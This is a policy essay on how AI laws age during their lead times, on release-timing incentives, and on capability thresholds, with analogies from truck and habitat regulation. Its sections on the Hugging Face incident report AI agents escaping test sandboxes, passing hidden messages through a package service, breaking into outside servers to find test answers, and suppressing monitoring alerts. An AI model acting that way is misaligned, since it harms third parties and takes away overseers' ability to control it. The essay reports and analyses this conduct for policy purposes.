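One way to compare these periods is by time horizon, the length of task, measured in the working time of a skilled human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. If time horizon doubles every d months, then over a lead time of T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T / d).

The table below uses a doubling time of four months, in line with estimates from 2026, and one of seven months, roughly the average METR found for 2019 to 2025. Applying both to every law makes the lead times comparable, but the results are not measurements of what happened in each period.

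| From adoption to | Months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's duties | 3 | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Illinois's first duties | 6 | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| New York's duties | 12 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| EU duties for new models | 14 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Illinois's framework and audit | 18 | 23-fold | 5.9-fold |
| EU fines | 26 | 91-fold | 13-fold |
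| EU deadline for legacy models | 38 | 720-fold | 43-fold |

Illinois's main duties begin about 18 months after the governor signed the Act, enough time for 4.5 doublings at the faster rate. If the best model could complete 16-hour tasks in July 2026, its successors in January 2028 would complete tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. At the slower rate, they would reach about 95 hours. Even then, the models covered by the first audits will be very different from those legislators knew when they voted.

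The longest period in the table ends in August 2027, when the EU's extension for older models expires. By then, those models will be at least two years old, and many newer ones will have been subject to the full duties from their release. A 720-fold advance at the frontier would therefore leave the exempt models far behind, unless their developers had kept improving them. It would not mean that 720-fold better models had escaped the rules.

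Time horizon is also a narrow measure. Researchers estimate it mainly from software tasks with clear success criteria, usually at a success rate of 50 per cent, so a model with a horizon of 16 hours will fail about half of the tasks of that length. It does not measure help with biological weapons, persuasion or a model's tendency to deceive its developer. Danger also does not grow in proportion to time horizon. A 23-fold increase could leave one risk unchanged and create another. The figures are best read as a sign of how much can change between a rule's adoption and the date it applies.

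How much this change weakens a law depends on the type of duty. A requirement to assess a model before release applies to whatever models exist when the requirement begins, including types nobody foresaw, so lead time delays the duty without making it obsolete. A fixed number, such as 10^26 operations, becomes more outdated throughout the lead time as training methods improve.

Legislators settle such numbers before adoption, so counting from adoption understates how much they age. According to Uuk, EU negotiators agreed on the structure of the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023. That was 20 months before the duties began, enough for five doublings at the faster rate. But legislators can respond to new technology until they finish negotiating. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit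 where Uuk works, and others warned about this gap that August, and governments and the European Parliament had added such rules to their positions by mid-2023. Uuk concludes that the EU adapted during the negotiations and was not simply overtaken by ChatGPT.

### When it pays to release early

A known effective date can give companies a reason to hurry. Releasing a model early pays when

compliance cost avoided > cost of haste.

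A developer that rushes a model to market before the law applies can lose sales because the product is less polished, take on extra engineering work and risk an embarrassing or harmful failure. The compliance costs it avoids depend mainly on how the law treats models already on the market.

A hypothetical company plans to release a model on 1 September, a month after a law takes effect. Complying would cost it $3 million upfront to prepare tests and documents, then $200,000 a month while it sells the model. Bringing the release forward to July would cost $6 million. The table shows how much the company would save in compliance costs by doing so, ignoring interest and the few weeks' difference in sales.

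| Treatment of models already released | Saving if it sells the model for 36 months | Saving if it sells the model for 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | $10.2 million: release early | $7 million: release early |
| Two-year exemption | $4.8 million: wait | $7 million: release early |
| No exemption | Nothing: wait | Nothing: wait |

If the exemption is permanent, the company avoids the whole cost and gains $4.2 million by hurrying. If the exemption lasts two years and the model sells for three, the company avoids only 24 months of the monthly cost. It still has to pay the initial $3 million when the exemption ends, so it would lose $1.2 million by hurrying. Without an exemption, the company would have all the duties from 1 August even if it released the model early, and hurrying would cost it $6 million.

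The last column shows a weakness of temporary exemptions. If the company withdraws the model after 20 months, before the two-year exemption ends, the exemption has the same effect as a permanent one. AI developers replace their models quickly, so a two-year extension can cover most or all of the time a model is on the market.

All three treatments have counterparts in current law. The EU's two-year extension for general-purpose models is a temporary exemption. Its rules for high-risk systems come close to a permanent one, since an older system only has to comply if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus delayed both the start of the duties and the cut-off for this exemption, giving companies at least 16 more months to release exempt systems. According to its recitals, a company that has lawfully sold one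 unit of a system can keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements.

The state laws mix the approaches. In Illinois, a large developer's safety framework must cover its frontier models, with no exception for older ones. The transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, so a developer that deploys a model before the Act takes effect never has to report on it unless it substantially modifies the model. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same trigger for transparency reports in all three states.

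Releasing a model early to avoid a transparency report saves a developer little, however. Illinois accepts a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model, if it contains the required information. A company that already publishes system cards would therefore gain almost nothing from an early release. Smaller developers would also save little, since their reports contain only basic facts.

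The European duties are more expensive, because they include evaluating the model, reducing its risks and protecting it from theft. But exempting a single model may save a large developer less than the invented example suggests, because a company that expects to release another model after the deadline needs testing procedures and compliance staff anyway. According to Uuk, more than twenty companies have signed the code of practice, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories have presumably accepted much of this fixed cost, so an early release would save them only the cost of covering one more model.

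The year without fines also weakened the incentive to release models early. A company willing to break the rules could release a model in September 2025 and comply by August 2026 with little risk of a fine. Only a company that meant to obey the law from the first day had a strong reason to release in July 2025 instead.

Maximum penalties differ widely between Illinois and the EU. In Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to National Law Review. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the first-violation maximum is 0.01 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, or 3 per cent. So if companies do rush to beat a deadline, it is more likely to be a European one. People in other fields have responded to the same kind of incentive by hurrying to build or produce before an announced limit took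 effect.

### When an update ends the exemption

Developers keep changing their models after release, so the value of an exemption depends on how much they can change a model before the law treats it as new. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. The extension to August 2027 covers a legacy model for this entire lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, notes that the provider's own later work never produces a new model, however much computation it takes.

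Suppose a company released the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples in June 2025, after training it with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning and releases a much more capable version. On the Commission's reading, this is still the same model, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. If the company had instead spent the same 2 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining a new model, that model would exceed the EU threshold and the company would have to comply immediately.

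Such updates can make a model much more capable. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 in Kaplan's comparison suggests how much a developer might improve a legacy model without a new pretraining run, although it does not prove that OpenAI built both models on the same run. The Commission's rule therefore exempts the kind of work that has produced many recent capability gains.

A company that modifies someone else's model faces a stricter test, the one-third rule. If an outside company carried out the 2026 update, it would exceed the example model's limit of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and appear to have duties immediately, although it would only have to document the modification. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that the extension covers a modified model if both it and the original reached the market before 2 August 2025, and covers neither if both came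 later. The case is harder when another company modifies an old model after that date.

The one-third limit can also miss important changes. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that institutions have materially changed the abilities of open models by fine-tuning them with modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the original compute. It advises companies to consider whether a change is significant enough to create a new model, even when they are below the limit.

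The Commission had good reasons to define a model broadly. If every update produced a new model, providers would have to restart their paperwork many times a year, and nobody could say exactly where one model ended and the next began. The broad definition also helps the regulator once the duties apply, because the provider must keep assessing the model's risks through every later update. Its weakness is limited to the period before August 2027. The guidelines are also not binding, so the Court of Justice of the European Union could decide that a heavily retrained model is a new one.

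In the American states, a substantial modification ends the exemption from the transparency report. The Illinois Act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. The framework is not due until 2028, so Illinois will have no required public standard during 2027, and afterwards each company will set its own. This gives developers a reason to split a large improvement into several small updates that they can each describe as minor.

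Under the European approach, a developer benefits from continuing to build on an old pretraining run, even if the improvements are large, while under the states' approach it benefits from keeping each improvement small.

### Releases around two deadlines

If effective dates strongly influenced developers, prominent models should have appeared just before them. The table lists ten releases by four leading American developers within about six weeks of either the European or the Californian date.

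| Deadline | Released before | Released after |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2 August 2025 | Grok 4 (9 July), Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August) | Claude Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss-120b (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August) |
| California, 1 January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February) |

GPT-5 is the clearest evidence against a rush to release models before the European duties began. OpenAI released it, its most important model of the year, on 7 August, five days after the duties took effect. The model was probably close to ready on 1 August, and a slightly earlier European release could have given OpenAI two more years to comply. Either OpenAI valued the extension less than a few more days of preparation, or it did not plan the launch around the law.

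Two other releases are harder to interpret because of the Commission's definition of a model. Google released Deep Think one day before the deadline, but it was a version of Gemini 2.5, which was already on the market, so Google may have had no need to hurry. Claude Opus 4.1 came three days after the deadline, but it was an update to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. If both came from the same pretraining run, Anthropic kept the extension despite the later date. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a new name means a new pretraining run, so they cannot be sure which releases the deadline affected.

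The Californian deadline is a weaker test. Three of the ten major models came out in the six weeks before it and none in the five weeks after. Developers may have rushed to beat the deadline, but companies also like to launch products before the end-of-year holidays. None of these models was among the three that Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 to be above 10^26 FLOP. If Epoch's estimates are right, California would not have required transparency reports for them, whether they came out before or after the deadline.

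Across both deadlines, five releases came before and five after. This rules out the possibility that every developer hurries to release its models before a law applies, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. If the laws had no influence and each release were equally likely to fall on either side, seven or more out of ten would come before the deadline about 17 per cent of the time, so even a moderate rush would be difficult to distinguish from chance. The releases are also not independent, because developers respond to one another's launches. A different choice of prominent models would also change the count.

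Release dates alone are also weak evidence of motive. A company may bring a release forward because of a competitor and gain a legal extension by accident, or delay one to finish the tests that a new law requires. Stronger evidence would come from developers' explanations of their timing, or from internal schedules showing that a launch moved after a regulator announced a date. The European deadline for legacy models, in August 2027, offers another way to check. If developers withdraw many older models shortly before the deadline, or keep selling heavily updated versions until then, the extension will have influenced their decisions even if it did not cause a rush of releases in 2025.

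## Do capability thresholds apply before the capability is in use?

A developer can keep a new AI model in-house for months before giving customers access. During that time it trains and tests the model and often uses it for research or programming, so a dangerous ability can exist and do harm before release. In principle, a capability threshold can trigger safeguards at any of these stages, but only after someone runs a test that reveals the ability. Developers have written most of today's thresholds for themselves, as part of their safety frameworks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and note that most such risk management is still voluntary.

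### Duties at each stage of a model's life

OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It describes High and Critical levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) legally requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A framework must explain how the company defines dangerous capabilities and tests for them, but the law lets the company set the threshold. A developer that sets a very high threshold still complies as long as it follows its published framework.

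| Stage | OpenAI's own rules since August 2026 | California SB 53, for large developers' models above 10^26 operations | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Monitor reinforcement learning that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights | Notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate crosses 10^25 FLOP; assess and reduce risks from then on |
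| Internal use | Monitor all use of Astra with tools | Framework must cover risks from internal use; send the state regular summaries | Keep assessing risks |
| Evaluation | Same monitoring as for training | Framework must explain how the company tests against its thresholds | Evaluate the model, including during development |
| Threshold reached | Stronger safeguards for development and release | Apply the safeguards in the framework; no separate notice to the state | Continue only if the company judges the risk acceptable |
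| Release | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments | Send the AI Office a report on the model |

California gives companies two duties concerning internal use of their models. First, a company's framework must explain how it reviews risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", a phrase the statute does not define. The framework must also cover the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight. Second, the company must send its summaries of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

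Three months is a long time between summaries. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold in that time, and an accident can begin and end before the next summary. The summaries also leave out models below the compute threshold, which according to McCandlish include most of the Claude models released in 2026.

The European AI Act's duties start with the main training run, but the Act applies to companies that place models on the European market. A company may therefore have no duties under the Act for a research model it never intends to sell, even if its staff use the model every day.

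Some American legislators want to regulate internal use more directly. The Center for AI Safety's August 2026 newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced a bill that would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The White House's arrangement covers only the period before release. Under it, companies can volunteer a model for up to 30 days of government testing of its cyber capabilities, according to the Center's *OpenAI agents covert cooperation*.

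### How OpenAI applied its Critical threshold to Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

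OpenAI was already using Astra when it began to suspect that the model met this definition. It had published ten results on open mathematical problems and, as the Center for AI Safety noted, credited them to an internal model called Astra. Then, over a few days in early August, Astra did unexpectedly well on programming and cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level.

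OpenAI responded by isolating the environments in which it tested Astra, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the protection of its weights. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these standards, which implies that some work had been going on without them.

It is less clear that the threshold caused a longer pause in training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It gave two reasons, the Astra finding and the attack on Hugging Face in July, and later linked the two-week pause to the attack. The clearest effect of the threshold itself was an extra monitoring rule. After 7 August, OpenAI required automated monitoring whenever anyone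 ran Astra with tools, but required it for other models of similar strength only in training and evaluation. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute of the monitored work.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it began the rollout two days later. By then it had stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI made a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also took over a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's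 account.

For the public version of Astra, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and trained the model to refuse more requests. In an OpenAI test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and account restrictions to catch the attempts that get past the model, about one in twelve in this test.

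The threshold delayed the release by up to 27 days and made the released product safer. It did much less to reduce the risk before 7 August. By that date, OpenAI had already trained Astra to roughly this level and put it to use. Anyone who stole the model's weights in the first days of August would have gained most of these abilities before OpenAI had recognised them. OpenAI also judged for itself whether the model was dangerous and whether the safeguards were good enough.

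Outside testers can improve that second judgement. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025 under its safeguards for biological risk, the British government's AI Security Institute had early access and found seven "universal" attacks, ways of defeating the safeguards that worked across many requests. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that OpenAI fixed all seven before release. But such a test protects the public only from the product's users, not from what the model does inside the company before release.

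### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running programs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from Internal Model 1, a research model the company never planned to release. Some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and Astra was not involved.

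The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack flawed software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure their full ability. OpenAI confined the agents to isolated virtual computers whose only link to the outside was an internal service that supplied software packages.

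Agents had been misusing that service since the spring. On 12 May, during training, one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and the service gradually became a message board. On 26 May, an agent used it to reach the internet. Later, some agents that got stuck on ExploitGym looked for the answers online and concluded that Hugging Face might have them. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into its servers using other people's credentials and previously unknown software flaws.

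OpenAI's staff had several opportunities to stop this. One team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled the later security problems did not know how significant these findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June about agents moving through the network, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the package service and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests.

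To find out whether a model has crossed a cyber capability threshold, a developer has to let it attack something, ideally with its safeguards off. The most dangerous moment can therefore come before the developer has the result that would justify strict containment. OpenAI ran its tests partly to decide what safeguards its products would need, but the tests had weaker safeguards than the products. It used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in many training runs and most internal programming work, but not in these evaluations. In a later reconstruction, OpenAI found that its current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure.

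Those figures come from OpenAI's own tests, run with hindsight. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to independently review only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends mostly on the company's account of the warnings missed in May and June.

Other developers had similar accidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April. Meta then found that its models had done the same, according to the Center for AI Safety. In each case, models under test caused the damage, and the companies discovered it only because they checked afterwards.

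### Why California did not require a report

SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents also applies to internal use. According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack because the law covers only incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm and expressly excludes safety evaluations of this kind. The law's text supports most of this explanation but is more open to interpretation, and it defines an incident in four ways.

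| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this causes death or injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Known damage far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
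| A frontier model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The exception for evaluations appears only in the fourth definition. It covers tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. ExploitGym is designed to test whether models can attack software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exception does not apply, and that the agents were deceiving OpenAI to defeat its controls when they exchanged hidden messages and forged administrator credentials. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" would help show increased risk. The company could reply that breaking through a barrier is different from deceiving the people who built it, and no court has decided the point.

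The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle. All four definitions apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI is probably a frontier developer, since Epoch AI places GPT-4.5 above that threshold, but the law makes reporting voluntary for incidents involving a company's smaller models. OpenAI says only that Internal Model 1 is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and doesn't give the training compute of either.

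The injury and damage requirements alone explain why the first three definitions did not apply, whatever the size of the models. The compute threshold could matter only under the fourth definition, and its effect there depends on a number that OpenAI has not disclosed. This weakens McCandlish's argument that the attack fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. Lowering the threshold would not by itself have made the attack clearly reportable. Legislators would also have had to define a serious loss of control as an incident even when nobody is hurt. California's November 2026 report recommends extending the disclosure rules in that direction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*.

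The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees are legally protected if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but the company itself has no duty to tell the Office of Emergency Services about such a danger. The office can therefore remain unaware of a near miss unless an employee reports it.

A report would also have told the public little. Residents cannot obtain incident reports through public records requests, and even the versions that legislators and the governor see may omit trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first summary of incidents is not due until 2027. If the attack had been reportable, the deadline for reporting it would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI linked it to its own tests. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the attack on 21 July, two weeks earlier, and in far more detail than the law would have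 required, but only after the victim had announced the breach.

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, defines reportable incidents more broadly. A serious cybersecurity breach involving a signatory's model counts even if nobody is injured, and a first report is due within five days. This rule would apply more readily to GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack than to a research model that OpenAI kept off the market.

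In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law, both of which apply to businesses of any kind. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

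One allegation fits SB 53's fourth definition better than the Hugging Face attack does. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in internal use had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched monitoring off. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception, that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

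### How far below the danger a warning line must be

A developer that tests its models only occasionally needs a safety margin, because a model can improve a great deal between tests. The growth formula used for lead times, 2^(T / d), applies here too, where T is now the number of months between tests and d is the doubling time in months. If tests are six months apart and capability doubles every four months, a model could become 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable before its next test. The developer therefore has to act by the time a model reaches the dangerous level divided by 2.8.

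Tests can also fail to reveal everything a model can do. If its real capability is h times what the tests show, the highest safe warning line W for a dangerous level D is

W = D / (h × 2^(T / d)).

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled human 100 hours, and that its time horizon doubles every four months. The table gives the highest safe warning line for tests that reveal the model's full time horizon and for tests that reveal only half of it.

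| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Warning line if tests reveal everything | Warning line if tests reveal half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 84 hours | 42 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 59 hours | 30 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 35 hours | 18 hours |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 12.5 hours | 6 hours |

The developer also needs time to put safeguards in place. For Astra, OpenAI took 25 days from the first warning to the announcement that its safeguards were ready. Adding a month for this to the six in the formula lowers the last figure in the six-month row from 18 hours to 15.

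A wide margin can make a developer pay for safeguards before they are needed. If the line were at 18 hours and the tests did reveal everything, the developer would be warned four to ten months before the model became dangerous, depending on when the next test fell. Testing more often is one way to reduce the cost of these early safeguards. Monthly tests would allow the line to rise from 18 hours to 42 with the same protection.

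The allowance for hidden ability is the hardest part to set, and events in 2026 suggest that it should be generous. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may remain hidden until release. A test of a single agent would also have underestimated the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face, which pooled their discoveries and computing power. OpenAI believes that this took them well beyond what any one of them could have done alone.

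A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, so nobody could have estimated h from Astra's 100 per cent on ExploitBench.

The formula also assumes that capability grows steadily on a scale where doubling is meaningful. Time horizon can be measured on such a scale, but the ability to find unknown software flaws may not be. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly between one version of a model and the next, a fixed ratio can't guarantee a warning.

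OpenAI has used two substitutes for a numerical margin. *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes the first, which is to plan as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity. The second is to act once OpenAI can no longer rule out that a model has reached a level, without waiting for proof. Both require evidence that a model is safe, which helps when tests are unreliable. But OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and named Astra as Critical on 1 September. With about seven months between the two levels, a developer that tested every six months could find a model at High in one test and almost at Critical in the next. The EU's code of practice calls for a safety margin that accounts for both improvement after the test and abilities the test failed to bring out, but it does not specify how large the margin should be.

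### Thresholds that developers have changed

Developers have revised their rules as their models approached the thresholds, sometimes making the rules stricter. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies in effect lowered the threshold by acting before tests had confirmed the capability. In August 2026, OpenAI decided it needed an approach that went beyond its Preparedness Framework and covered all stages of training.

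Promises to stop development, by contrast, have weakened. The first version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was High or lower. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

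Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one company stops while others continue, the dangerous capability still arrives, and the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace. The company that stopped also loses revenue and influence, and can do less research on the most capable models. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than a thousand employees of AI companies said in a July 2026 open letter that competitive pressure makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

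Critics reply that the companies still talk about restraint but have dropped the commitment. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain danger levels, even as they suggested in public that they were open to pausing. An exception for close competition also applies exactly when pausing would be hardest. If two companies are level and each has promised to pause only when well ahead, neither will stop, even if both would prefer that both did.

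The disagreement is about whether one company's pause reduces the total risk. Anthropic's argument is strong for the risk that criminals will use a powerful model, because criminals can turn to a competitor's product. It is weaker for accidents inside a laboratory. When OpenAI stopped training runs after the Hugging Face attack, its agents could do no damage through those runs, whatever other companies were doing.

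OpenAI's pause is also some evidence that a leading developer can withstand a short interruption. It cost the company money and delayed its research, yet Astra still came out in early September, and OpenAI later shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. But the evidence is limited, because the pause lasted only two weeks and followed a public accident, and OpenAI could end it when it chose. An open-ended pause, with competitors catching up, would be much harder to sustain.

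SB 53 lets a large frontier developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose model is approaching a threshold in that framework can therefore raise the threshold before explaining why.

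## What happened in other fields when limits were announced in advance?

The first compute threshold in legislation began to apply to AI developers in August 2025. An earlier US reporting requirement, under Executive Order 14110, had lasted only about a year. By May 2026, outside estimates put only about eighteen models above the European threshold, the lowest in force. This record is too short to show how developers respond to a threshold. Regulators in other fields have been announcing limits for decades, and economists have measured how truck buyers, forest owners, employers and merging companies reacted. Many hurried to act before a rule could apply to them, or stayed just below its threshold. The size of the response varied a great deal, and some rules that looked similar produced almost none.

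### Trucks bought before a stricter engine standard

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted emission standards that cut the soot and nitrogen oxides permitted from heavy diesel engines by about 90 per cent each, starting with model year 2007. The EPA expected a new truck to cost $3,230 more to buy and $4,600 more to run over its lifetime, while manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. Trucks already on the road did not have to meet the new standards, so a haulage company could avoid these costs by buying early.

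Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for early purchases in monthly US sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015. They compared actual sales with the number they would expect given the state of the economy, the oil price, the year and the season. In the seven months before July 2007, which they take as the start of the standard, companies bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than expected. In the seven months afterwards, they bought about 5,200 fewer a month than expected. Sales over the whole period averaged about 14,400 a month, so the increase before the standard was nearly a third of the average.

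The spike and the slump roughly cancel out, which suggests that companies changed when they bought trucks but not how many. The published version, *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (2018), puts the number of trucks bought early at 31,164 and the environmental damage over their lifetimes at up to $118 million, or about $3,800 per truck. Early buying also had a small environmental benefit in the economists' model, because the new trucks pushed some of the oldest and dirtiest ones into retirement.

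The size of the effect is uncertain. Oil prices rose by 66 per cent in 2007, which also affected truck sales, and the economists had no good comparison group. Canada was unsuitable because it adopted the same standards at the same time. The estimated increase fell to about 2,250 trucks a month when they looked at five months on either side of the date instead of seven, and rose to about 7,400 with six months. NADA, the American vehicle dealers' association, cites a survey estimate of 104,077 early purchases, more than three times the economists' total. That estimate goes back to 2005 and comes from an industry with an interest in showing that strict standards disrupt the market.

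The consultancy ERM (2022) found no sign that early buying had affected employment in truck manufacturing around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022) reports that Kenny Vieth of ACT Research, which analyses the truck market, said it was nonsense to claim there had been no early buying. Both could be right about 2007, since a factory can raise production for a few months by using overtime instead of hiring. ERM also used data on cars and light trucks, which Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected as a comparison because oil prices and the economy affect their sales differently.

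Other deadlines for truck engines produced weaker or less certain effects. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no comparable spike around the standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010. They point out that the 2007 standard was the most expensive to meet and required technology that many haulage companies did not know and may not have trusted. Lam and Bausell (2007), however, found that truck production rose by 20 to 23 per cent in the six months before the 2002 deadline. They measured production, not sales, and acknowledged that other uncertainties might have contributed.

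### Forests cut before a woodpecker arrived

The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to damage the habitat of an endangered species, but only where the species lives. In the pine forests of the American South, the red-cockaded woodpecker nests in trees that are usually more than 70 years old. A landowner there could cut down a forest freely until a colony moved in. Under the 1985 guidelines, protecting the land for a single colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales.

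Lueck and Michael (2003) tested whether landowners cut their trees sooner when woodpeckers lived nearby, in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*. They used government surveys of 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina in 1984 and 1990, and counted the known woodpecker colonies around each plot. They compared harvesting on plots with many and few colonies nearby, allowing for tree age and species, land quality and timber value. The table shows the estimated chance that an owner harvested a plot between the two surveys.

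| Age of the trees | No colonies within 15 miles | 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
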